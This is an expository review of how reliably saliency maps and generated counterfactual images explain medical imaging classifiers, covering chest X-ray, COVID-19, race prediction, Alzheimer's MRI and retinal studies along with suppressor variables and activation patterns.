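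The table shows pneumothorax first and pneumonia second. "Changes" means that the map of a fully randomized network differed from the original map at least as much as the maps of two different X-rays differ from each other. The last two columns show whether the maps of two separately trained networks had an SSIM above 0.5.

| Method | Beats average map | Changes with random weights | Repeatable, same architecture | Repeatable, other architecture |
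|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| SmoothGrad (averages maps of noisy copies) | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Integrated gradients | no / no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no |
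| Guided Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / yes |
| XRAI | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |

XRAI had the best overlap and the best repeatability, but its maps did not change enough when the network's weights were randomized. The high scores and the failure may both arise because XRAI builds its maps from regions of the image that stay the same whatever the network has learned. An edge detector would be perfectly repeatable for the same reason. Repeatability is therefore good evidence for a method only if the method also passes the randomization test. Guided Grad-CAM was repeatable and passed that test on both collections. Adebayo and colleagues had rejected it, but Arun's group used a different pass mark and different images, which probably explains the disagreement.

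In the pneumonia dataset, SmoothGrad maps from a network with random weights overlapped the boxes better than maps from the trained network. Good overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a map reflects what a network has learned.

*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, the journal version published in 2021, tests how well heat maps locate abnormalities, which is not quite the same as testing whether they show what the model uses. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that a network might detect pneumothorax from a chest tube, much of which lies outside the outline of the pneumothorax. An accurate heat map of that network would mark the tube and therefore score badly.

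### Heat maps against radiologists

A larger comparison, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, followed in October 2022. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the study. The team tested seven methods on ten findings, using 668 X-rays from 500 patients at Stanford. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew outlines as a human benchmark.

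The main measure was intersection over union, which divides the area that two outlines share by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The team also recorded the hit rate, which is how often the hottest pixel of a map fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM did best overall among the seven methods, but averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for small findings and complicated shapes. For lung lesions, the IoU was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The radiologists' outlines also varied considerably, and their best average IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

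The most puzzling result was for support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, which the networks detected with an AUC of 0.969 even though the hottest pixel fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Grad-CAM may be too coarse to mark a thin tube, or the networks may have relied partly on something else, such as signs that the patient was lying in a hospital bed. Saporta's team stresses that low overlap cannot show whether the fault lies with the map or the model. This ambiguity matters even more for a supposed discovery, because nobody has an outline of the right answer to compare the map with.

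### Removing the marked region, or putting it back

In a deletion test, which needs no outline, researchers cover the region that the map marks and check how much the model's output changes. The output might change just because a grey patch on an X-ray is unlike anything in the training images, so a fair test includes a comparison with random regions of the same size.

Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, tested heat maps on X-rays of COVID-19, other lung opacities and healthy lungs. They started from a blurred X-ray, restored the pixels that the heat map ranked highest and tracked how the network's prediction recovered. XRAI and ScoreCAM, a gradient-free variant of Grad-CAM, did well on the accuracy-based measure. But on the measure based on the network's probabilities, randomly selected pixels did better than Grad-CAM and several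 other methods.

Grad-CAM may still have marked relevant places. If the useful information is spread over the whole lung, scattered pixels might restore more of it than one solid patch. In that case, however, a map with one hot patch gives the wrong impression of how the network works.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from convolutional networks designed before 2020. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how much weight to give each one when combining them. These weights, called attention, can serve as a heat map.

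*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) compares a transformer with an older convolutional network on three collections of 3D scans. A radiologist rated 50 maps from each collection without knowing which model had produced them. Of the convolutional network's 150 Grad-CAM maps, 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion and none highlighted the lesion's core. The transformer's attention maps were better, but this again tests overlap and does not show that the transformer used what its maps marked. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) comes closer to testing that. It presents a transformer built to be interpretable patch by patch. Randomizing the weights changed its maps greatly, but this was tested only on ordinary photographs.

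Reviews from 2026 suggest that medical researchers still seldom run such tests. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* covers 14 studies. Five judged their explanations only by whether they looked plausible, seven measured the explanations' quality on the study's own data, and two measured it on outside data. None tested how the explanations affected the doctors who read the mammograms. In one benchmark the review cites, Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on a test of whether the hottest point falls on the lesion. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* still describes heat maps as potentially unstable and sensitive to how the images are processed.

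### Glaucoma: agreement with doctors on one dataset

A reassuring match between a heat map and medical knowledge may not carry over to other patients. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues trained 20 networks to detect glaucoma from photographs of the optic disc (*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, 2023). Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and thins the rim of the disc, usually first in the upper and lower parts of the side nearest the temple. Sigut and colleagues divided the disc into six sectors, counted everything around it as a seventh, and recorded which sector contained most of each map's strongest marks.

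On the study's own test photographs, the results for glaucoma roughly matched the textbook pattern. The temple-side sector ranked first in 23.1% of maps and the sector just below it in 17.2%. This order did not hold on three public collections. In one of them, REFUGE, the area outside the disc ranked first most often, while in DRISHTI-GS1 the nasal side of the disc rose to second.

Sigut and colleagues conclude that agreement with medical criteria was lost along with some of the networks' accuracy. In the third collection, G1020, this is expected, because the networks did no better than guessing and had no correct reasoning for a map to reveal. REFUGE is a better test, since the networks still classified 81% to 89% of its photographs correctly (averaging the rates for healthy and diseased eyes). There, the lower temple-side sector still ranked first more than twice as often in glaucoma (14.4%)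 as in healthy eyes (6.4%), so more of the agreement remained than the ranking suggests. The ranking is also biased towards large sectors, which collect more marks by chance.

The maps also differed between networks, with an average correlation of only about 0.125 across architectures. Even for a single network, Grad-CAM and occlusion maps correlated weakly. Sigut and colleagues warn against attributing all of these differences to flaws in the heat maps. If a photograph contains several signs of the same disease, two networks may learn to use different signs and be equally accurate, so their maps should differ. For someone looking for new medical knowledge, a map from one network can at best show what that network relies on, and another network may rely on something else.

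### COVID-19: a heat map leads to a shortcut

Heat maps have helped researchers find out what a network was doing. In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks on similar data. Their 408 COVID-19 images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sets of images therefore predicted the label perfectly. The networks lost half their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spain.

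The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the tokens that mark left and right, arrows added to the published figures, the corners of the image and the patients' shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues hypothesized that the model might be using these features and tested this by editing the X-rays. They swapped the tokens between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it, and for comparison they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

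In the image without COVID-19, the new token raised the predicted log odds of the disease by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. In the other image, it lowered the odds by a factor of about 280. The reported p-values imply that four of the 1,000 random swaps had a larger effect in the first image and none did in the second (present author's calculations). Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

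This is good evidence for a claim about what the model uses, and most of it came from the editing. The heat maps were made with a method related to integrated gradients. Integrated gradients failed all of Arun's tests, but the heat maps were still good enough to suggest where to look.

It also helped that the tokens lie outside the lungs. When a heat map highlights a letter "L" at the edge of the film, the location is nearly enough to identify the feature, and anyone can cut out the letter and paste it elsewhere to test it. When a map highlights part of the lung, the relevant feature could be the lung's density, its texture or the shape of a vessel, and none of these is easy to move to another image.

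COVID-19 researchers have since developed ways of checking for shortcuts in advance. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, describes networks that each look for one particular shortcut. They showed that image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a widely used collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This approach requires someone to specify the shortcut first, whereas a heat map can draw attention to one that nobody had thought of. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason researchers had no clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models a year into the pandemic.

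### Race: a strong signal with no location

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White), which they treat as a social rather than biological category. Radiologists generally believed that race was almost impossible to recognize from an X-ray. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on new chest X-rays from the same source and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

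Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation of how the model predicted race. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, breast density with 0.54 and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Bone density is higher on average in Black patients, but the model's AUC stayed at 0.94 or above after they clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays to remove that information.

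The search for a location was no more successful:

- Heat maps showed no region that consistently mattered. After the researchers covered the marked regions, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67.
- They divided the X-rays into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough for almost the full performance.
- They filtered out either the fine detail or the broad shapes. Networks did well on images without broad shapes even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray.
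- They shrank the images. Even at 4 × 4 pixels, the prediction was better than chance.

Deletion tests work poorly on a signal like this. If each of nine squares is enough on its own for the model's prediction, covering one changes almost nothing, and the test makes every square look unimportant. Heat maps also work poorly here because they can only rank places, and a ranking means little if the information is nearly everywhere.

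Networks may recognize a patient's race from a chest X-ray because technicians take or process the images differently for different groups of patients. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks still recognized race when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. That doesn't rule out this explanation, because the same machine can take pictures with different settings. In 2024, William Lotter reported that technical factors in taking and processing chest X-rays influenced networks' race predictions in two of the collections that Gichoya's group had used. These factors probably explain only part of the networks' ability to recognize race.

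Disease might also contribute more than the diagnoses alone suggest. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on a set in which diseases were equally common in each group, the AUC dropped to 0.75. They do not explain why, but the cause could be a smaller training set or the loss of disease differences that the network had been using.

The evidence for confounders is stronger in ultrasound videos of the heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the networks relied on known confounders to predict race. This does not settle the question for chest X-rays, where predictions of race were much more accurate and did transfer.

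It is well established that chest X-rays contain a signal, but no named feature accounts for it. Nobody can say whether the signal is a medical finding or a result of how hospitals take the images. Researchers have since used generated images to look for candidate features.

### What readers add to a heat map

Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner, two members of Gichoya's team, and their coauthor Beam had argued in 2021 that heat maps leave an "interpretability gap". A heat map shows a region but not the reason a doctor wants, so people assume the reason they expect. If the map of a pneumonia model marks part of a lung, a radiologist will assume that the model has detected the cloudy area there. But the model might have responded to the border of the heart or to a texture produced by the scanner, and the map would look the same. A plausible map can therefore increase trust in an unreliable model.

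Delavari and colleagues' hypothesis about macular swelling in women with diabetes, for example, is reasonable for an ophthalmologist to propose, because diabetes often makes the macula swell. But the heat maps contained no information about swelling.

The usual reply is that an unreliable heat map can still be a useful source of hypotheses if someone tests them by other means. The COVID-19 case supports this, and Delavari and colleagues used heat maps in the same way when they measured features of healthy eyes. In this role, a misleading map wastes time but does not produce a false finding.

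Researchers disagree more seriously about what to rely on instead. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommended thorough validation on internal and external data, and warned against requiring explanations before hospitals use a model. DeGrave and colleagues, by contrast, consider explanations a prerequisite for clinical use, because external validation can miss a shortcut. For a claim of discovery, DeGrave's position seems stronger, since validation can show that a prediction holds elsewhere but cannot identify which feature produced it.

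It is still unclear how much the heat maps contribute. An ophthalmologist asked to guess how men's and women's retinas differ would probably mention the optic disc and the vessels without seeing any map. Researchers could test the maps' contribution by giving one group of experts maps from a trained network and another group maps from a network with random weights, then counting how many of each group's hypotheses are confirmed by measurements on new patients.

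## Brain scans: why an important region need not be a diseased one

The tests on chest X-rays check whether a heat map reflects the model. Even if a heat map from a network that recognizes dementia passes all of them, dementia may not affect the brain region it marks. A model can rely heavily on a region that is the same in patients and healthy people, because that region helps it interpret another one. Most readers would still conclude that dementia affects the marked region.

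### Helpful but unrelated to the disease

The hippocampus, a brain structure needed to form memories, shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease. It also tends to be smaller in people with small heads. A small hippocampus can therefore reflect either disease or a small head, and a model can diagnose Alzheimer's more accurately if it takes skull size into account. This would be true even if people with Alzheimer's had the same range of skull sizes as everyone else.

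Statisticians call a measurement like skull size in this example a suppressor variable. It has no association with the label, but it improves the prediction because the model can use it to remove noise from another measurement. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers about this with a very simple case. One measurement, $x_1$, is the signal of interest $s$ plus noise $d$, and another, $x_2$, is the same noise alone. The best model subtracts one from the other:

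$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad \hat{y} = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The table applies this to the hippocampus, with invented numbers. The signal is 1 in healthy people and −1 in patients. A large head adds 2 and a small head subtracts 2.

| Person | Signal, $s$ | Hippocampus, $x_1$ | Skull, $x_2$ | Model output, $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, large head | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy, small head | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
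| Patient, large head | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Patient, small head | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Hippocampus size alone has a correlation of only 0.45 with health, because the healthy person with a small head has a smaller hippocampus than the patient with a large head. Skull size has a correlation of 0 with health. Together, the two sizes predict health perfectly, with a weight of 1 for the hippocampus and −1 for the skull. Anyone who took the size of each weight as a measure of how much the disease affects that region would wrongly conclude that Alzheimer's affects the skull as much as the hippocampus.

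The unrelated measurement can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, one measurement correlates with the label at 0.83 and the other at 0.04, which differs from zero only by chance. The best model reaches 0.92 by giving the unrelated measurement twice the weight of the related one. This ratio depends on the units, and it is high because the unrelated measurement varies much less. If both had the same spread, the unrelated measurement's weight would be a little under half the other's (present author's calculation), which is still far from zero.

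A heat map that highlights the skull in the hippocampus example is accurate about the model. Replacing each person's skull size with the average makes the model misclassify two of the four people, so the map passes a deletion test. The map would also look the same after retraining and change if the weights were random. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) object to deletion tests in general because these tests reward a method for highlighting suppressors. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The output in the table is uncorrelated with skull size because a larger head raises both measurements and the two effects cancel.

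The problem affects most of the popular methods. For a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, gradient maps simply show the weights. Haufe and colleagues say that integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP also assign importance to suppressors, as do counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to the input that alters the output. Using a simple model does not prevent this, since the model in the table is already very simple. The examples prove that large misleading weights can occur, but not how often, and they may be uncommon in real brain data.

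### Activation patterns instead of weights

The remedy that Haufe's group proposed in 2013 is to report how strongly each measurement varies together with the model's output. This is its activation pattern. For measurement $j$ and a single output it is:

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}$$

In the table, all the averages are zero and the output has a variance of 1, so the pattern value for each measurement is the average of that measurement times the output. For the hippocampus this is $(3 - 1 - 1 + 3)/4 = 1$, and for the skull it is $(2 - 2 - 2 + 2)/4 = 0$.

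The group also tried this on simulated recordings from 64 sensors in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. Across 100 datasets, the models' weights correlated with the true signal pattern at between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on the type of model, while activation patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. In every repetition, the weights were large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Repeating a study on new patients would therefore appear to confirm the false finding.

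Brain researchers now call the conversion the Haufe transformation. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of connections between brain regions, reports transformed values because the raw weights would be misleading.

When a linear model is fitted by ordinary least squares, however, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance of each measurement with the label. Researchers could compute the same map without a model, by comparing each region between patients and healthy people, so the model improves diagnosis but doesn't help them discover which regions differ.

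Activation patterns do not remove confounders, so a region could appear in the pattern only because a hospital scanned its patients and its healthy volunteers on different machines. They also cannot separate two brain processes that tend to occur together. If the model removes the noise imperfectly, the leftover noise shows up in the pattern.

The formula also applies only to linear models. A deep network can respond to a combination of features in a way that no single weight or covariance captures, so the idea has been harder to extend to networks.

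### Benchmarks with a known answer

Nobody knows what the correct heat map of a real diseased brain looks like. Haufe's group and its collaborators have therefore built artificial images where they choose which pixels are related to the label.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, reused the 8 × 8 grid and trained linear models on 100 datasets of 1,000 images each. They scored each explanation method by an AUC, the chance that it ranks a pixel related to the label above an unrelated one. Even when the models classified almost perfectly, LIME stayed at around 0.6, while methods based on activation patterns came close to 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, did moderately well but gave the corner with only signal less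 importance than the corner with only the disturbance.

The advantage of activation patterns shrank when the task became nonlinear. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested 16 methods on one linear and three nonlinear tasks, using T-shaped and L-shaped blocks hidden in 64 × 64 images. No method was best overall. Explanations usually got worse when neighbouring background pixels were correlated, which turns some of those pixels into suppressors. With these correlated backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods on two of the nonlinear tasks. PatternNet, which extends activation patterns to neural networks, did well on the linear task but poorly when the shapes moved.

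One of these tasks also exposes a problem with the group's definition of importance. The group proposes that a feature can be important only if it is associated with the label by itself. In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, and the label depends on whether they are equally bright. Each shape is bright equally often in both classes, so neither is associated with the label by itself, though together they determine it. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes as important because they built the task so that the label depends on them. Applied strictly to real brain scans, the rule would exclude the kind of interaction that researchers hope a network will find.

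Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, tested heat maps on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of about 1,000 healthy young adults. They added three to five artificial lesions to each image, either round or irregular. The networks had to tell the two types apart, and nearly all were right more than 90% of the time. For each heat map, the researchers checked how many of the strongest pixels lay inside a lesion. The maps ranged from very good to very poor, even though the researchers looked only at 2,371 images that every network had classified correctly, so a correct classification does not guarantee an accurate map.

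Researchers have more recently tried to fix the methods. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, a 2025 paper, introduces PatternLocal, which approximates a network with a linear model around one image and then converts that model's weights into an activation pattern. According to Haufe and colleagues, it has improved results on nonlinear benchmarks. Its value on real scans, which have no ground truth to check explanations against, remains unproven.

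*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, February 2026) suggests that suppressors may not be the main problem. It describes networks trained to distinguish cats from dogs, with a translucent watermark added to some of the photographs. In one version of the training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In another it was equally common in both, and in a third it was absent. The networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative.

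The heat maps barely reflected this difference. The presence of the watermark in a test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in how much importance the five methods gave to that area. Whether the watermark had been informative or equally common in training explained only 2% to 3%. Some of the importance is legitimate, because a network has to discount a watermark that covers part of the animal. But the importance was highest for networks trained without the watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how bright or sharp-edged each part of the image is. They did not test Grad-CAM, and their images were ordinary photographs, so the figures may not apply to brain scans.

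### Alzheimer's disease and the hippocampus

Studies of Alzheimer's disease have often judged explanation maps by whether they highlight the hippocampus, a region already known to be affected. In *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) computed LRP maps for a network that detects the disease on MRI scans. The maps varied a lot between patients but assigned much of the importance to the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus. The researchers took this agreement with the literature as support for the method.

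*Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues, 2021) compared the importance of the hippocampus in each person's map with its measured volume. The correlation was about −0.86, so the smaller the hippocampus, the more it counted towards the diagnosis. A method that only traced edges would be unlikely to produce this result. But LRP divides up the network's output score, so the total importance across the brain is higher for patients whom the network rates as more clearly diseased. These patients also have a smaller hippocampus, which could explain part of the correlation.

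Other work on the same disease found that networks may depend on how researchers prepare the scans. Before training, researchers often use skull-stripping software, which removes the skull and scalp from the image and leaves the brain on a black background. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, trained networks on scans of 128 patients with Alzheimer's and 290 healthy people. Heat maps showed that features outside the brain tissue influenced the networks' decisions. The team then trained new networks with a penalty for relying on such features. These networks were more accurate, and their maps concentrated on brain tissue. But because the penalty pushes the maps toward brain tissue, a map that stays inside the brain is no longer independent evidence that the network has learned about the disease.

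Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of scan preparation in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. They trained networks on different versions of 990 scans from patients and matched healthy people. In some versions they reduced the scans to pure black and white, which destroys the fine texture of the tissue but preserves shapes. The networks did about as well with these versions. LRP maps highlighted the brain contour produced by skull-stripping, and the team concluded that the networks were using it as a shortcut.

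The maps are weaker evidence than the black-and-white scans. The brain's outline against a black background is one of the sharpest edges in a skull-stripped scan, so a method that favours sharp edges might mark it regardless of what the network had learned. The black-and-white scans show that a network does not need texture to reach this accuracy. They do not prove that a network trained on the full scan does not use texture, since it could rely on texture or shape if both carry the same information.

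Whether the outline is a shortcut is also debatable. The whole brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, so the outline may reflect partly the disease and partly how the software cuts around a shrunken brain. Researchers could separate these two effects by removing the skull from the same scans with several programs and checking whether the predictions change.

Sometimes a heat map does not single out any candidate biomarker. *A Deep Learning Model to Predict a Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease* (Ding, Sohn and colleagues, 2019) used positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which here show how much sugar each part of the brain consumes. The network predicted who would be diagnosed with Alzheimer's an average of more than six years in advance, with an AUC of 0.98 in 40 patients from outside the training data. But the heat map covered the whole brain, and the researchers could not derive any biomarker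 from it that a person could name. As with race in chest X-rays, there was a strong signal but no feature to measure. The test group was also small, which leaves some doubt about how strong the signal is.

### Checking a map against the literature

Brain-imaging researchers seldom test their explanations rigorously. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 75 studies. Of these, 26 did not evaluate their explanations, 31 evaluated them only qualitatively, typically by judging whether the marked regions made sense, and 18 used some quantitative measure. Other researchers can rarely run the missing tests themselves. *Predictive modelling of brain disorders with magnetic resonance imaging* (O'Connell, Cannon and Ó Broin, 2023) found that 49 of 55 studies shared neither code nor model weights, so nobody else could recompute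 a heat map from the original network.

Agreement with known anatomy is some evidence in favor of a heat map. If a network detects Alzheimer's accurately but its heat map never marks the hippocampus, there is reason to suspect the map, the network or the data. When a map does mark the hippocampus, the evidence is weaker the more easily a bad map would have marked it too. Researchers could check this by computing the same overlap for an edge detector and for a network with random weights, as Oliveira's group did with its artificial lesions.

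When a map marks both the hippocampus and a region that nobody has linked to the disease, the correct result for the hippocampus does not show that the new region is involved too. In the 2013 simulation, the models gave weight to the lower left corner, where there was a signal, and to the upper right, where there was none. A researcher who already knew about the signal in the lower left might have trusted the map and reported the upper right as a discovery.

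Judging maps by their agreement with expert knowledge also penalizes real discoveries, because a map that correctly shows an unknown sign of disease looks like a mistake. Oliveira and colleagues give this as a reason for not using expert annotations as ground truth. They add that experts can be wrong, and point out that researchers are now challenging the assumed causal role of certain protein deposits in dementia. Because expert knowledge may change, agreement with it is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a map.

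Researchers therefore need to measure a new region directly, as with the features of the retina, in new patients and in healthy people matched for age, head size and scanner. If the region does not differ between the groups, it may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with other regions. Researchers could test the second possibility by measuring those regions together.

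## Generated images that show what changes a prediction

A heat map shows where a region is, but researchers still have to decide which of its features to measure in new patients. A counterfactual image, which is a generated version of a real image altered so that the model's prediction changes, can help them decide. Researchers can compare the two images and describe the difference. For example, if a heat map marks an eyelid, the model may be responding to its colour, its thickness or make-up. If the prediction changes when the generated eyelid has added eyeliner, researchers can be more confident that the model is responding to make-up.

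The simplest way to change a prediction is to adjust every pixel slightly along the gradient. With an ordinary network, the resulting image often looks unchanged to people and so explains nothing. Researchers therefore usually add a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images of the same kind. The generator makes the change visible, but it can also introduce changes unrelated to the model.

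### Adding and removing a swollen macula

*Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation* (Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2020) used generated images to explain a puzzling result about diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the macula. The reliable way to diagnose it is optical coherence tomography (OCT), a three-dimensional scan that shows how thick the retina is. A fundus photograph is flat, so doctors who screen photographs look for hard exudates, yellow deposits of fat that often accompany the swelling. A network trained on these doctors' judgements detected the swelling with an AUC of 0.74. The same kind of network, trained on the same photographs but with labels from the scans, reached 0.85. The photographs apparently contained a sign of swelling that the doctors weren't using.

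To narrow down the region, the researchers first cropped the photographs to circles of different sizes around the optic disc or the fovea and trained a new network on each of 16 cropped versions. Most of the information came from the area around the fovea. Grad-CAM maps for the network trained on scan labels were also centred on the fovea, while those for the network trained on doctors' labels marked the exudates.

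They then trained a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate between two classes of images. One generator, $g$, adds oedema to a photograph $x$ that has none, and the other, $f$, removes it from a photograph $y$ that does. Each generator competes with another network that tries to tell its output from real photographs. Training also rewards round trips that end where they began, which discourages unnecessary changes:

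$$f(g(x)) \approx x, \qquad g(f(y)) \approx y$$

Narayanaswamy and colleagues applied the same generator up to four times in a row to exaggerate the differences. Exudates consistently appeared when $g$ added oedema and faded when $f$ removed it, as any ophthalmologist would expect. The area around the fovea also consistently became lighter with oedema and darker without it, but the change was so subtle that people could see it only after several rounds. The researchers believe that the darkening accentuates the dip of the fovea, which is a small pit.

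The researchers kept the classifier out of the generators' training because a generator could have learned to change the prediction by altering pixels in ways people can't see. They used the classifier afterwards to check the generated images. If it separates real photographs with an AUC of 0.85, translating every photograph perfectly into the opposite class should lower the AUC to 0.15, measured against the original labels. The AUC did fall, and fell further with each round.

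Finally, the researchers measured real photographs. They drew ten concentric circles around the fovea and computed the average red, green and blue inside each, which gave 30 numbers per photograph. A small model that used only these numbers reached an AUC of 0.763. The presence of exudates alone gave an AUC of 0.741, and the two together gave 0.822, compared with 0.847 for the network. Adding the colour averages closed about three quarters of the gap between exudates alone and the network (present author's calculation).

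This is good evidence that colour around the fovea contains information about swelling that exudates do not. It is weaker evidence for the claim about brightening, because 30 colour averages also reflect the patient's pigment and the camera. The test photographs came from the same dataset as the training photographs, so the result still needs external validation.

### How StylEx isolates single attributes

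A CycleGAN changes everything at once, so a striking change such as new exudates can distract from a subtle one. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, most of them at Google, used a method called StylEx to vary one attribute at a time. They worked in four steps.

They first trained a classifier and checked that it worked on held-out images, with an AUC of about 0.8 as their guide value.

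Next, they trained a generator. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the generator turns the list back into an image. Training rewards images that look realistic, resemble the original, and get the same response from the classifier as the original did. Without the third requirement, the generator could leave out a faint detail that affects the classifier's prediction but contributes little to the overall appearance.

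The third step is an automatic search. Let $s$ be the list of numbers that controls the style of an image, $G$ the generator and $C$ the classifier's prediction. The search changes only the $j$-th number, by a fixed multiple $k$ of its standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and records the effect:

$$\Delta_j = C\big(G(s + k\,\sigma_j e_j)\big) - C\big(G(s)\big)$$

Here $e_j$ is a list with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The program does this in both directions for many images and counts how often the prediction shifts by more than 0.15. A shift from 0.40 to 0.50 would not count. It discards attributes that raise the prediction in some images and lower it in others, then ranks the rest.

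Finally, a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists looked at pairs of images in which one attribute was stronger or weaker. An ophthalmologist or a chest radiologist described what was changing, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier. In a Google post with the same title as the paper, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) list the panel's four categories: a known association, an association known in the literature that could merit further statistical study, a new association, and a probable confounder or other bias.

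The team tried this on eight tasks. Three used photographs of the front of the eye from a diabetes screening programme in Los Angeles, three used retinal photographs from UK Biobank, and two used chest X-rays. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over several months.

| Image | Prediction | AUC | Changes that raised the predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.873 | Spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflection from the pupil |
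| Front of the eye | HbA1c of 9% or more | 0.702 | Paler eyelid margin; thinner pale ring around the cornea |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye; more eyeliner |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.939 | More visible choroidal vessels |
| Retina | Smoker | 0.708 | Wider veins |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.778 | Narrower arteries |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | 0.969 | Larger left ventricle; wider centre of the chest; different exposure |
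| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.961 | More visible bones; smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones |

Four of the eight AUCs are below the guide value of 0.8, although two of those are close to it. The HbA1c classifier has the lowest AUC, and it is also the source of the pale eyelid margin, which Lang and Cole-Lewis present as a possible new signal.

### Known signs and artefacts

Doctors already knew many of the attributes. Spokes in the lens are typical of one kind of cataract, smoking widens the retinal veins, high blood pressure is associated with narrow retinal arteries, and anaemia makes the vessels on the white of the eye less prominent. Nobody had given the classifier or the generator any information about these signs, so the method can recover real signs. However, as with the hippocampus in brain scans, recovering a known sign doesn't show that the unfamiliar ones found alongside it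 are also real.

Eyeliner was the clearest artefact. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin and the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear make-up. A heat map would have marked the eyelid, and an ophthalmologist might well have looked for a sign of anaemia there.

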